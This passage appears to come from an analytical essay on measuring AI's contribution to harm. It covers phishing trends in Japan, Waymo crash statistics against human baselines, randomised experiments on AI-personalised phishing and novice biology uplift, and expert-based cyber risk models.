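| 2019 | 55,787 | 27.4 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 224,676 | 25.3 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 526,504 | 33.0 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | 968,832 | 43.7 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | 54.1 | 8.7 |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | 55.5 | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | 51.1 | 10.4 |

Reports grew seventeenfold in the three years before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and two and a half times in the three years after. The one striking jump that fits ChatGPT's timing is in online bank theft, which rose almost sixfold in 2023. But card fraud rose by only 24 percent that year, although better Japanese should have helped criminals with both. Kato links the growth in bank theft to criminals stealing one-time passcodes and entering them on the bank's real site while the victim is still typing on the fake one.

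In 2025 phishing reports rose by 43 percent in Japan. Worldwide, APWG (2026), an international anti-phishing group, counted 3.8 million attacks, 1 percent more than the year before. The 42-point gap is a poor difference-in-differences estimate of the language barrier's effect, because the Japanese and worldwide figures measure different things and Japan had a local reason for the rise. Criminals had discovered that some online brokers let anyone with a password trade shares, so they broke into accounts and used them to push up the price of shares they already owned. According to Japan's Financial Services Agency and the Council of Anti-Phishing, there were 316,414 reports of emails posing as brokers in 2025, which could account for up to 43 percent of the year's increase in phishing reports.

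The reports then fell steeply in February 2026, which Kato attributes to the disabling of botnets and hijacked home internet connections that criminals had used to send their emails. The share of emails that appeared to come through China dropped from about 70 percent to 5 percent. If the number from elsewhere had stayed constant, this alone would have cut the total by two thirds. In September there were 94,661 reports, less than half the monthly average for 2025, according to TECH+'s *氏名入りフィッシングメールを確認、9月の報告件数は約15%増* (2026). Worldwide, the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows a fall of only 17 percent between the three months up to January and the three months after. AI had not become worse at Japanese, so the number of emails must depend heavily on other things. In October a security company was still telling reporters that AI had broken the language barrier and made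 Japan the world's main target, according to J-CAST News's *サイバー攻撃急増で警察は「にわかハッカー」追跡中！* (2026).

The number of phishing emails is a poor measure of harm. Duncan, a security researcher who is not Japanese, reports in *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails* (2026) that he has been getting such messages for at least a year and that his spam filter catches them all. Meanwhile, losses from internet-enabled fraud in Japan, which include investment and romance scams, rose by 45 percent in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026).

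Comparing crimes within Japan avoids some of these problems, but the results don't fit the language-barrier explanation well either. The police agency reports that losses from "special fraud", in which gangs deceive victims without meeting them, often by phone, nearly doubled in 2025. These gangs recruit people through Japanese social media, so they needed translation less. Card fraud, which relies heavily on phishing, fell. The number of tech-support scams, the crime in which the use of AI translation is confirmed, fell by 30 percent, but total losses from them rose by 40 percent, so the average loss per victim doubled. Better Japanese might have helped criminals keep victims talking for longer, but the police also helped their Indian counterparts arrest six suspects that May, which may have changed who was still running these scams.

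### Testing the idea across languages

Japan is only one language community, and it is too unusual to settle the question. A better study would include many languages and score each using archived scam messages sent before November 2022. Native speakers could read these scams mixed with genuine messages and mark the ones that no native speaker would have written. The score would be the share of scams they marked. Researchers could then subtract the share that readers still mark after a current model rewrites the same scams, because if AI also writes a language badly, its speakers can still recognize scams by their wording.

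The outcome should be the share of people who lost money, measured by surveys that asked the same questions throughout. To account for national events, researchers could compare written scams with a crime that needs no writing, such as card skimming. Suppose written scams rise by 30 percent and card skimming by 10 percent in the formerly protected languages, while written scams rise by 15 percent and card skimming by 5 percent in the others. The estimate is (30 − 10) − (15 − 5), or 10 percentage points. It leaves out any effect of AI on written scams that is common to all languages, including English.

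The number of languages limits what such a study can detect, no matter how many people answer the surveys. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, the gap between the two crimes' growth rates has a standard deviation of 25 points across countries, which is modest compared with the swings in Japan. With ten languages in each group, the standard error would be 25 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 11 points, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 31 points. Detecting a four-point difference would take more than 600 languages in each group, and few languages have usable crime surveys.

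Studying timing could help more than adding languages. Models learned to write well in different languages at different times, and researchers can date each improvement by giving old models the same writing test. If scams rose across languages in the same order as the models improved, a botnet or a loophole at Japanese brokers would not explain the whole sequence well.

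## Accident rates where the denominator is known

AI's effect is easier to measure in self-driving car crashes than in fraud. Researchers have little doubt about which crashes involved the AI, American companies must report those crashes to the government, and one company, Waymo, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Researchers can therefore compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, although they still have to choose a fair baseline and wait until there are enough crashes to compare.

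### How many miles are enough

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet is exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−rate × *n*). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

rate × *n* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *n* ≈ 3 / rate

Human driving results in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without killing anyone has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one.

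Kalra and Paddock published this result in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. That distance is enough only if no one dies during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would have only a 9 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

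Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer takes far longer. Over *n* miles, such a fleet falls short of the human death toll by (human rate − fleet rate) × *n*, while chance moves its own toll by about √(fleet rate × *n*). Kalra and Paddock required the shortfall to be 2.49 times the chance variation, for 80 percent power:

*n* = fleet rate × (2.49 / (human rate − fleet rate))²

This gives 11 billion miles. The paper also gives a figure of 5 billion, but at that distance the power is only 50 percent. The multiplier is 2.49 instead of the usual 2.8 because the test can detect only an improvement. A test that could also show that the cars were more dangerous would need about 14 billion miles.

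| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

If a fleet is 20 percent safer, the difference becomes clear only after about 99 deaths or about 99 injuries. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the difference shows up sooner in injury data.

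Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as fixed, but they warned that it changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) it has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. A fleet could therefore gain or lose a 20 percent safety advantage over human drivers without any change in its own driving.

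### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. Its published reductions imply these counts:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
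|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are somewhat too narrow. The reductions are still far too large to be due to chance. Detecting an 82 percent reduction takes far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20 percent reduction.

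The reduction varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

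Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines*, using a different method. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They took the crash reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), removed duplicates, and read the crash descriptions. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 percent met or possibly met that standard.

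Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), although that estimate is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, the Waymo struck the other vehicle twice and was struck 13 times.

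### Choices that change the size of the reduction

Leaving out minor crashes affects the result most. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight, and Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the IIHS sample. Dividing these by 50 million miles gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 percent more than the human rate. A researcher who compared the raw reports with police data would have concluded that the cars were much more dangerous than human drivers.

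Towing is also a poor sign of severity. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. The automated car was usually the stationary one, so greater damage probably does not explain the difference. Operators tow any car that cannot go back to driving itself.

A comparison can also go wrong by counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for a self-driving fleet. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right human baseline is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is compared with human drivers.

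Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 percent lower than the human rate with this correction and 74 percent lower without it.

The choice of streets makes a bigger difference. Teoh and colleagues used the average for each city's whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The table compares their human rates, in injury crashes per million miles:

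| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the corrected IIHS figure, probably because its cars spend much of their time in the dense centre, where crashes are more common than in the suburbs. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its own benchmark and 64 percent below the corrected IIHS figure. Neither benchmark shows the cars doing worse than human drivers. Weighting by neighbourhood is fairer in principle, but an estimate that depends on it this heavily is less certain than its confidence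 interval suggests.

The cyclist data have the same problem. Teoh and colleagues found a ratio of 1.19 for crashes with bicycles, but this was based on only three Waymo crashes and had an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo reports 86 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes than expected. Its benchmark is about 0.24 such crashes per million miles, while the IIHS data show 0.05 police-reported bicycle crashes per million miles. The difference is presumably because there are more cyclists downtown.

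Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could be injured. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes, and airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car.

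The average human driver may be the wrong comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent-model cars. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on anyone calling the police, but the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo. Nobody has a good estimate of how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot yet be compared with them.

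### Whether the cars cause fewer deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but this is weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers on the same kinds of roads were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

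At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo drove to June 2026. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It reports three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless the count omits crashes for which Waymo could not get the police report. The difference from six would be statistically significant only if no more than one of the three was fatal.

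If Waymo's cars have 80 percent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, they would need to drive about 330 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it may have passed that point before the end of the year. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely too, but a rare software fault that appeared only at high speed could keep deaths from falling as much.

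### Old miles and new roads

Most of Waymo's figures combine every version of its software. An example on its website gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the current total leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The software may have improved, but Waymo also moved into new areas and may have changed how it counts.

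Pooling can also hide a decline in safety. If a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, which the fleet now covers in about three weeks, it would add seven crashes to the 183 and raise the overall rate by less than 4 percent.

Waymo's published rates also leave out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred the cars from freeways from 11 November after the problem recurred, with three cars driving into a closed work area on Highway 101. There were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not have changed a freeway crash rate even if Waymo had published one, and we can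 infer very little about this hazard from the 82 percent reduction on city streets.

### Companies without published mileage

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls autonomous vehicles the one AI field where the denominator problem "largely does not exist". That is true of Waymo but not of its competitors. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors, and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either.

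California collects some mileage data. According to the California State Assembly, companies drove 4.2 million driverless test miles there in the year to November 2025. Human drivers would have had about six injury crashes over that distance at the average rate in the IIHS study, too few to judge the companies separately.

Earlier figures from San Francisco suggest that Waymo's results do not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found about 14 crashes of any severity per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and about 60 for Cruise's. The rate for Uber drivers was 15.5, but two other estimates for human ride-hail driving were 36 and 50. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles, which implies about 45 crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have 12 crashes over that distance at the Uber rate, far fewer than Cruise,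 but 38 at the highest rate, a difference that chance could explain. AI may therefore have added crashes at Cruise while preventing them at Waymo.

Without mileage data, Jang compared the mix of crash types instead. The share of crashes in which a car turned across oncoming traffic was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also smaller. This comparison can't show which group crashes more often, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo also accounted for 79 percent of the driverless crashes, so the results are only a loose guide to the rest of the industry.

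All of these studies depend on what companies write in their reports. Jang used a language model to read the reports. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model missed this in 19 of them, apparently because the companies' wording was misleading.

### How many crashes AI prevented

By Waymo's figures, its marginal contribution is 841 fewer injury crashes (183 − 1,024). A study that tested only whether AI had increased crashes would miss this benefit.

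The calculation assumes that people would have driven all of those miles if Waymo had not. But some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, and the cars drive many miles empty. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the baseline is 512 crashes and Waymo's contribution is 329 fewer. Total crashes would have risen only if less than 18 percent of the miles replaced human driving. This share could fall as robotaxis become cheaper and more common. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit, and a crash rate per mile would not show this change.

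### Driver assistance and clinical AI

Driver-assistance systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, steer and brake while a person watches the road and is ready to take over. Researchers rarely know how far people drive with these systems on, or how closely they watch the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

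Even a company that published the mileage could easily give a misleading rate. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles in cities, whether or not the system is on. If people do 80 percent of their driving with the system on freeways, and 80 percent of their driving without it in cities, the rates are 1.6 crashes per million miles with the system and 3.4 without it. The system then appears to prevent more than half of all crashes. Researchers could correct this with mileage for each type of road, but they would also have to include in the system's rate crashes that happen just after an inattentive driver takes back control.

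Hospitals count adverse events, but they seldom record which decisions AI influenced. Santoro describes three possible denominators: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to AI advice, and every patient encounter in which AI plays any part. Suppose a hospital has 12 adverse events in a year among 1,000 patients whose care involved AI. Clinicians made 5,000 decisions with AI advice, and the software produced 200,000 outputs. The rate is 12 per thousand patients, 2.4 per thousand decisions or 0.06 per thousand outputs. If an update doubles the number of outputs, the rate per output halves even if the number of adverse events stays the same.

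Santoro thinks better logging in health records could let hospitals count AI-assisted decisions and calculate an accident rate for them. But clinicians may use AI more often for difficult cases, and those patients would do worse on average with or without it. To find out whether AI caused or prevented harm, researchers would need a controlled comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked unaided.

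## Experiments on uplift and the step to population harm

In a randomised experiment, chance determines who gets AI, or who receives an AI-written message, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. Researchers study both groups over the same period, so a new scam or a police raid should affect them equally, and there is no need to assume parallel trends. The experiment measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. But it usually measures only one step towards harm, such as a click on a link, and estimating a country's losses from that requires further assumptions.

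### Phishing a university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes an experiment run as part of regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers searched the web for 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. Language models summarised that information and wrote most of these people a personalised email, typically about a conference or a collaboration. A phishing expert wrote to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got either a generic password notice written by people or a generic survey invitation written by a language model.

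| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0 percent for the emails personalised by AI, because it divides the clicks on them by emails sent. It reports that personalisation almost tripled the click rate.

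That headline comparison isn't fully randomised. The 3,731 employees without public information all got a generic email because nobody could personalise one for them. They made up 86 percent of the generic groups and clicked less often. The researchers randomly assigned the employees who had public information, and 5.9 percent of those sent a generic email clicked (32 of 547). Among them, personalisation by AI therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 2.5.

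The factor also depends on which email the criminal would have sent otherwise. These figures cover only people with public information:

| Alternative to an email personalised by AI | Its click rate | AI's click rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4.9% | 2.1 times |
| Generic, written by AI | 6.8% | 1.5 times |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | 0.43 times |

AI doubles the success rate of each message for a criminal who used to send everyone the same template. If the criminal already writes templates with AI, personalising the messages raises the success rate by about half, though the interval for that ratio (0.96 to 2.4) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. A skilled fraudster who used to research each victim would get fewer than half as many clicks per message by handing the job to these models.

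The two generic emails did about equally well, but the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between them. The 95 percent interval for the AI version's click rate runs from 1.6 percentage points below the other email's to 0.9 points above it, or from about 40 percent lower to 20 percent higher in relative terms. The experiment also used only one email of each kind, and the two were about different things. A dull survey may have cancelled out the advantage of better prose, and sending the same two emails to more people would not reveal this.

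Some features of the study probably kept click rates down. The university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers used small models they could run on their own hardware, and in a brief trial ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. They consider their click rates a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. But they had also set the spam filter to let their emails through.

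More information about a target did not always make phishing more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3 percent of the emails personalised by AI, about half the rate of the others. Wrong or vague details may explain this, because they made people suspicious in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026). That study showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that a worker said they would open the link rose by 28 percent with each level. The workers knew the emails were fake, so the 28 percent is weaker evidence than observed clicks.

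An earlier experiment shows how little a small sample can establish. *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) describes sending four kinds of phishing email to 112 people. The click rates, reported as ranges, were 19 to 28 percent for ordinary phishing emails, 30 to 44 percent for emails by GPT-4, 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules, and 43 to 81 percent for GPT-4 with the same rules. The researchers chose the sample size assuming a large effect. With about 28 people per group, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from a 23 percent click rate only if the increase was more than 30 points. GPT-4's advantage over ordinary phishing emails could easily be luck, but the advantage of the emails people wrote using the rules is too large to be luck.

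### When hardly anyone succeeds

Experiments have even less power when success is rare. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had eight weeks to complete a series of difficult laboratory tasks without help from staff.

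Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a difference that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for 80 percent power to detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

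Researchers can recover some statistical power by also measuring partial progress, which is more common than complete success. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval is also consistent with no effect.

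Larger trials are hard to organise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. They were divided among four fields and three groups, which left about 44 people per group in each field, fewer than in the laboratory trial.

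AI helped novices much more with biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the contrast only suggests that a person who gets better answers from AI may still fail in the laboratory. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, which are considerably less capable than those of late 2026.

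### From clicks to losses

Fraud has the same problem, since a criminal who gets more clicks does not necessarily steal more money. Suppose a share *p* of fraud attempts uses AI, and each of these is *u* times as successful as it would have been without AI. If the number of attempts and the defences against them stay the same, total harm is the old total multiplied by (1 − *p*) + *pu*, so

proportional rise in harm = *p*(*u* − 1)

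In a hypothetical case, AI writes 14 percent of the emails and triples the clicks on each. The 14 percent is the minimum that Hao and colleagues estimated for business email compromise. Total clicks rise by 0.14 × 2, or 28 percent. If only one fifth of that increase carries through to losses, losses rise by 5.6 percent.

The gain can shrink like this if the extra people AI persuades to click are harder to defraud. Suppose 1,000 ordinary emails get 50 clicks, and five of those people lose money. AI raises the clicks to 150, but the extra 100 people are warier once they see the fake website, and only two of them lose money. Clicks have risen by 200 percent and victims by 40 percent, one fifth as much.

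Oest, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sunrise to Sunset*, followed real phishing attacks from start to finish. At least 7.42 percent of visitors to the phishing pages gave away their login details and then suffered a fraudulent transaction, according to PhishingBox's *New research finds that 7.42 percent of victims who visit phishing sites*. If that percentage were the same for AI-written emails, three times the clicks would mean three times the losses, however low the percentage is. To learn how much of the increase in clicks carries through to losses, researchers would have to track the losses of people who clicked on each kind of email. No ethical experiment can do that with real thefts, but a bank could do it with records of actual attacks.

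Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to the invented case | Rise in losses |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| AI writes half of the emails | 20% |
| AI emails get 1.5 times the clicks, not 3 | 1.4% |
| AI emails get 0.43 times the clicks | −1.6% |
| The whole gain in clicks reaches losses | 28% |
| One twentieth of the gain reaches losses | 1.4% |

Doubling either the AI share or the fraction of the gain that reaches losses doubles the result. Doubling *u* from 3 to 6 multiplies it by 2.5, so a given percentage error in *u* matters most. But the fraction that reaches losses is the largest source of uncertainty here, because it could be anything from almost nothing to one, while researchers have at least measured the AI share and the click rates. Even the 5.6 percent rise in the basic case is less than half the smallest rise that the British survey of businesses could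 reliably detect.

The AI share of emails may also be the wrong value for *p*. Oest and colleagues found that a small group of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89 percent of victims. If AI were used in all of those campaigns and no others, *p* measured by harm would be 0.89, and losses in the invented case would rise by 36 percent. If AI were used only in the other campaigns, losses could rise by at most about 4 percent, however many emails it wrote.

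Criminals also have to get the money out. *Phishing and Money Mules*, a 2010 paper on American bank fraud, argues that the bottleneck is recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords. Mules are the often unwitting accomplices who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that banks cannot reverse. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* similarly concludes that emptying an account is extremely hard even with the password. Suppose a gang breaks into 100 accounts a month but has enough mules to empty only 60. If AI triples the number of accounts to 300, the gang still empties 60, and losses do not rise. If the gang had enough mules for 120 accounts, the number emptied would rise from 100 to 120.

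This argument is weaker for scams in which victims send cryptocurrency themselves, since no bank can reverse those payments. AI could also help gangs recruit money mules. Losses would then rise even if AI made no difference to the phishing emails, and an experiment that counted clicks would not detect the increase.

### More attempts and better defences

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but AI makes each attempt faster and cheaper. In the university experiment, writing 100 personal emails by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes and produced 24 clicks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports that an automated email cost about three cents and took 45 seconds on a single graphics processor. In the same 11 hours and 40 minutes, the system could have written about 930 emails. At its click rate, which was less than half that of the handwritten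 emails, these would produce about 97 clicks, four times as many.

Defenders can use AI too. If *v* is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it, *f* is the fraction of the gain in success that reaches losses, and *d* is the share of losses that AI defences prevent, then

losses with AI / losses without AI = *v* × (1 + *pf*(*u* − 1)) × (1 − *d*)

This assumes that the extra attempts are as successful as the rest, which is generous to the criminals, because people who get more scam emails may grow warier. With the other inputs from the invented case, the results are:

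| Extra attempts | Losses prevented by AI defences | Change in total losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | +5.6% |
| 20% | None | +27% |
| 20% | 15% | +8% |
| 20% | 25% | −5% |

A modest rise in the number of attempts therefore adds far more to losses than the better emails do. If attempts rose by 20 percent, AI defences would have to prevent about 21 percent of losses to cancel the increase, compared with 5.3 percent if attempts did not rise.

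Substitution between crimes reduces the total further. Suppose email fraud had 1,000 victims a year before AI and, without AI defences, now has 1,267. If the gangs made time for the extra emails by dropping phone scams that would have caught 107 people, AI has added 160 victims. A study that looked only at email fraud would count 267, overstating the effect by two thirds.

The evidence on defences is thin. When the university researchers tested TU Braunschweig's commercial spam filter on their phishing emails, it flagged one of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues asked an early version of Claude how suspicious each email in their test was, and it recognised 15 of 16 phishing emails. But the test included only four emails from the researchers' own inboxes, far too few to show how often such a filter would block genuine mail. Lukosiute and colleagues leave open whether AI's net effect on cybercrime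 will be good or bad.

### Risk models built on expert estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, applies similar arithmetic to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. For each, it calculates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker must complete every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the steps' success rates. Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, and an attempt has three steps with success rates of 50, 40 and 10 percent. The chance of completing all three is 2 percent, so the gangs succeed 100 times a year. If each success does $200,000 of damage, the annual total is $20 million. If AI brings in 10 percent more gangs, lets each make 20 percent more attempts, and raises the success rate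 of the hardest step from 10 to 15 percent, these fairly small changes together almost double the damage, to $39.6 million.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, describes a test of the expert judgement behind the baseline values. The researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests that expert review would catch gross errors, though the test involved only one expert.

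The effect of AI is harder to estimate. The researchers asked nine experts what each number in the model would be if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty from two standard tests of AI hacking skill. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers, and then revised them. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

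The nine experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. Where people and the model estimated the same scenario, the people expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average. At least part of the fall therefore comes from how the model estimated uncertainty rather than from any effect of AI on crime.

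These models make explicit the assumptions that people usually leave vague. Two experts who disagree about ransomware can find out whether they disagree about the number of gangs or about one step of the attack. Experimental results can sometimes replace guesses. The TU Braunschweig click rates, for instance, could inform the first step of a phishing scenario.

The output is still a structured forecast, not an observed effect, because the calculation does not compare damage in places or periods with and without AI. If the experts are all wrong in the same direction, the result will be wrong too, and its range may be misleadingly narrow. The models also include no response by defenders to criminals' use of AI, so *d* is zero throughout. The researchers call the numbers illustrative and warn against reading them as predictions of actual risk.

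Data on actual harm could in principle refute such a forecast. The companion paper gives an example: if a model predicts ten times the baseline damage but the yearly figures show no change, the model should be reviewed. The FBI's loss totals would probably show a tenfold rise in all online crime. They could not test a prediction of a 20 percent increase, and even a doubling of one kind of attack might not be noticeable in the total.

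No data series exists for the most extreme scenarios. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. An attack on that scale would black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption caused by any previous cyberattack on a grid. Researchers can estimate the chance of such an attack only by reasoning through its steps.

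## What regulators can conclude from weak evidence

Regulators often have to decide on a rule before anyone can estimate AI's marginal contribution to a harm with useful precision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. According to the review, AI-generated scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The review makes no policy recommendations, and researchers disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

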